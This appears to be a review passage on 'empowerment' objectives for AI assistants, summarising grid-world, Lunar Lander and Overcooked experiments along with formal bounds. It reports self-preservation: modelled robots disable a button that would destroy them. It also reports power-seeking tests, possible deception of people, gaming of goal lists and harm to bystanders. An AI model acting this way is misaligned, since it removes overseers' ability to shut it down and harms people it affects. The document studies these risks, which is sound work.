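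Distinguishing power as an end from power as a means requires a different kind of test. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests for each separately. To measure intrinsic preference, it gives the model multiple-choice questions about situations in which the model has no obvious task, and scores the share of answers that favour power. To measure instrumental pursuit, it has the model act as an agent with a task to complete. A model that takes power only when a task requires it should score low on the first test and could score high on the second. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what an agent does, so a stronger test of intrinsic preference would check whether an agent uses a working password that is within reach but not needed for its task.

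## Rewarding an agent for other people's options

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. Several researchers have proposed applying the same formula to someone else, so that a robot would maximise a person's empowerment. The robot would not need to know what the person wanted. It would open doors, clear obstacles and keep the person alive, because a trapped or injured person can bring about fewer outcomes.

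### From the three laws to an assistant

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws are hard to program because they rely on ordinary language, and even courts argue over what counts as harm. Salge and Polani looked for quantities that a robot could compute instead. Their robot protects a person by keeping that person's empowerment high, and protects itself by keeping its own empowerment high. Instead of obeying the person, it preserves the influence that the person's actions have on it.

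Salge and Polani treated this as secondary to the robot's main job and did not present it as a complete ethics. The proposal still includes the robot's own empowerment, so the concern about power applies to that part.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) kept only the person's empowerment and added it to the assistant's ordinary reward. In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal.

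| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from all the cells | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the cell the person wanted. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the block stayed. The empowerment assistant avoided this but was slower. With its help, the person needed an average of 4.8 steps from the centre, compared with 2.57 when the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct.

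Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An artificial copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's reward included a small empowerment bonus, and 17 per cent of the time without it. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

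The bonus only roughly approximated empowerment. It measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random simulated runs, and that spread can include movement the player doesn't control. The player and copilot also shared one set of controls. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the bonus helped, but weaker evidence that it helped by increasing human empowerment.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead used effective empowerment, measured as the information that the person's current action gives about a later state. They tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained by imitation rather than a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 points with this assistant, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it inferred the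 partner's reward and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' substitute.

Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward if the horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Ji and colleagues' guarantee for unknown tasks needs a similar assumption.

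Someone who always walks straight from the hall to the kitchen has 0 bits of effective empowerment in the hall, however many other rooms are open. An assistant could therefore raise its score by making the person less predictable, without giving them any new options.

### Influence without getting what one wants

Suppose a person has one of four goals, and an observer considers all four equally likely. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a chain of inequalities that connects the person's empowerment with their chances of reaching the goal:

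$$B\;\le\;I(G;\xi)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}.$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $A$ the person's actions and $\xi$ everything that happens during the run.

- $\mathfrak{E}$ is the person's closed-loop empowerment over the whole run.
- $I(A\to\xi)$ is the directed information from the actions they actually take to what happens.
- $I(G;\xi)$ is *goal revelation*, or how much an observer of the run learns about the goal.
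- $B$ is a floor calculated from the person's chance of attaining each goal if they pursued it.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour, including the person's own. The middle one holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The first follows from considering an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they ended up with. This guess is usually right if people usually get what they want and no outcome satisfies two goals. Fano's inequality converts the observer's error rate into a minimum number of bits. With two goals that the person attains 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is 0.53 bits.

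None of the inequalities holds in reverse. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' main example, the person has three steps and the assistant chooses between two interfaces. The first lets the person go directly to any of the four goals. The person can go to one goal at one of three times or not go at all, which makes 13 possible runs and an empowerment of $\log_2 13=3.70$ bits. The second blocks every goal but gives the person seven useless switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices per step and an empowerment of $3\times\log_2 8=9$ bits.

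The table adds two variations. In one, the goal interface is rewired so that each choice leads to a goal the person didn't intend. In the other, the person with the switches gives up and flips them at random. All figures are in bits.

| Situation | $B$ | $I(G;\xi)$ | $I(A\to\xi)$ | $\mathfrak{E}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals available | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Goals available but rewired | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
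| Switches only, person pursues the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Switches only, person flips them at random | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and adding more switches would strengthen that preference. The example is artificial, but the problem is common. People care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies, so most of what they could change about a room matters as little to them as the switches do.

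Rewiring makes every attempt fail, but an observer who knows the wiring can still tell what the person wanted. Empowerment also stays the same because, as with the robot whose controls were reversed, it is calculated as if the person compensates for the rewiring.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments where neither problem could occur, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was rewired. Each environment had 50 states. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in only 58 per cent of environments, but the state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Empowerment can therefore be a reasonable guide when everything a person can influence might matter to them.

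### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals into the measure itself. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, the robot estimates $C_g$, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced a little for each step of delay. The estimate uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, and takes the robot's own policy into account. The person's power is

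$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta=2$. Two goals that the person can certainly reach are then worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each are worth 0 bits.

The robot needs a list of possible goals such that every state of the world satisfies at least one of them, but it doesn't need to know which goal the person has. Suppose the list contains the four goals from the example and a fifth, "anything else", which the starting state already satisfies. If we ignore delay, the working interface scores $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits. The switches and the rewired interface both score 0.

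But the result depends on which goals are on the list. If every arrangement of the switches counted as a separate goal, the person could reach 64 of them in three steps, and the switches would score 6 bits, again beating the working interface. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive general human goals from what language models have learned. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this measure could game the choice of goals.

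Modelling human error changes how the robot behaves. Suppose a person tells the robot to take one of two actions but names the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot asks for confirmation once before it acts. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting the intended action from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second confirmation would lower it slightly. They argue that a robot maximising ordinary empowerment would gain nothing by asking.

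They also argue that their robot would not overwhelm people with choices, but with $\zeta=2$ it may still offer too many. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option. Under the formula, the ideal menu has 19 options, but the person would pick the right one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a menu of four. A higher $\zeta$ would shorten the ideal menu.

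The concern about power still applies when people depend on the robot. Heitzig and Potham find that, for most settings of their model, the robot lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. They also expect that the robot might gain more power than the people it serves, or mislead people about one another if false beliefs would help them reach more goals.

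Ordinary human empowerment also gives a robot a reason to prevent its own destruction, even though the robot isn't rewarded for having power itself. Suppose a person can bring about 64 outcomes at each step with the robot's help and 16 without it. A button that destroys the robot is a 65th option, which adds about 0.02 bits per step. If the person presses it, they lose 2 bits at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would leave the button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about once in 9,000 steps.

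### People whom the assistant isn't helping

Helping one person can also reduce what others can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 5×5 grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each walked to a goal, which then moved to another cell. One version of the assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and another tried to infer the user's goal. Neither version received a reward for what happened to the bystander.

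Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment over the run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
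| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box didn't, because freeing the bystander never helped the user.

The percentages don't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders elsewhere, because Yang and colleagues counted any loss, however small, and the program that generated the layouts deliberately started the user where boxes could trap them. Yang and colleagues also calculated empowerment as if the bystander would move at random, which they think removed the assistant's incentive to freeze the bystander. This may partly explain the low figure of 27 per cent, and an assistant with a better model of the bystander might behave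 differently.

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts. In the 106 where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's success at reaching goals.

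A sum can still sacrifice one person to another. If the user goes from 3 bits to 5 while the bystander goes from 1 bit to 0, the total rises from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that resists this:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The higher $\xi$ is, the more weight the formula gives to whoever has the least power. With $\xi=1$, the same change lowers $P$ from 0.68 to −0.04, and no further gain for the user could make up for the bystander's loss. The robot would still need a model of everyone its actions might affect.

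Giving everyone their own assistant may not solve the problem either. Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums joined by a tendon, each controlled by an agent that maximised its own empowerment and treated the other's actions as interference. The agents cooperated when they were similarly strong, but otherwise one dominated. Assistants that each considered only their own user might compete in the same way.

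### Options that people want to give up

Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop people having children. The numbers can be the same as for the button that destroys the robot. If having a child is one option among 65 and leaves a person with 16 options at each later step, removing the option lowers the person's empowerment by 0.02 bits per step, while letting them take it lowers it by about 2 bits per step. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would remove the option if it thought they were likely to take it.

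Many important choices have this form, including marrying, choosing a career and making a promise. People value such options partly because taking one settles something. People also value having their actions make a difference, which empowerment does capture, but it counts differences they don't care about equally.

Heitzig and Potham's measure excludes useless switches if the list of goals leaves them out, but it weights every listed goal equally. Having a child still counts as only one goal, though it may put many others out of reach. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those more weight. This would give the robot a reason to protect the commitments a person wants to make, but it would also bring back the risk of a wrong guess, like the one that left Du and colleagues' simulated person waiting beside a blocked goal.
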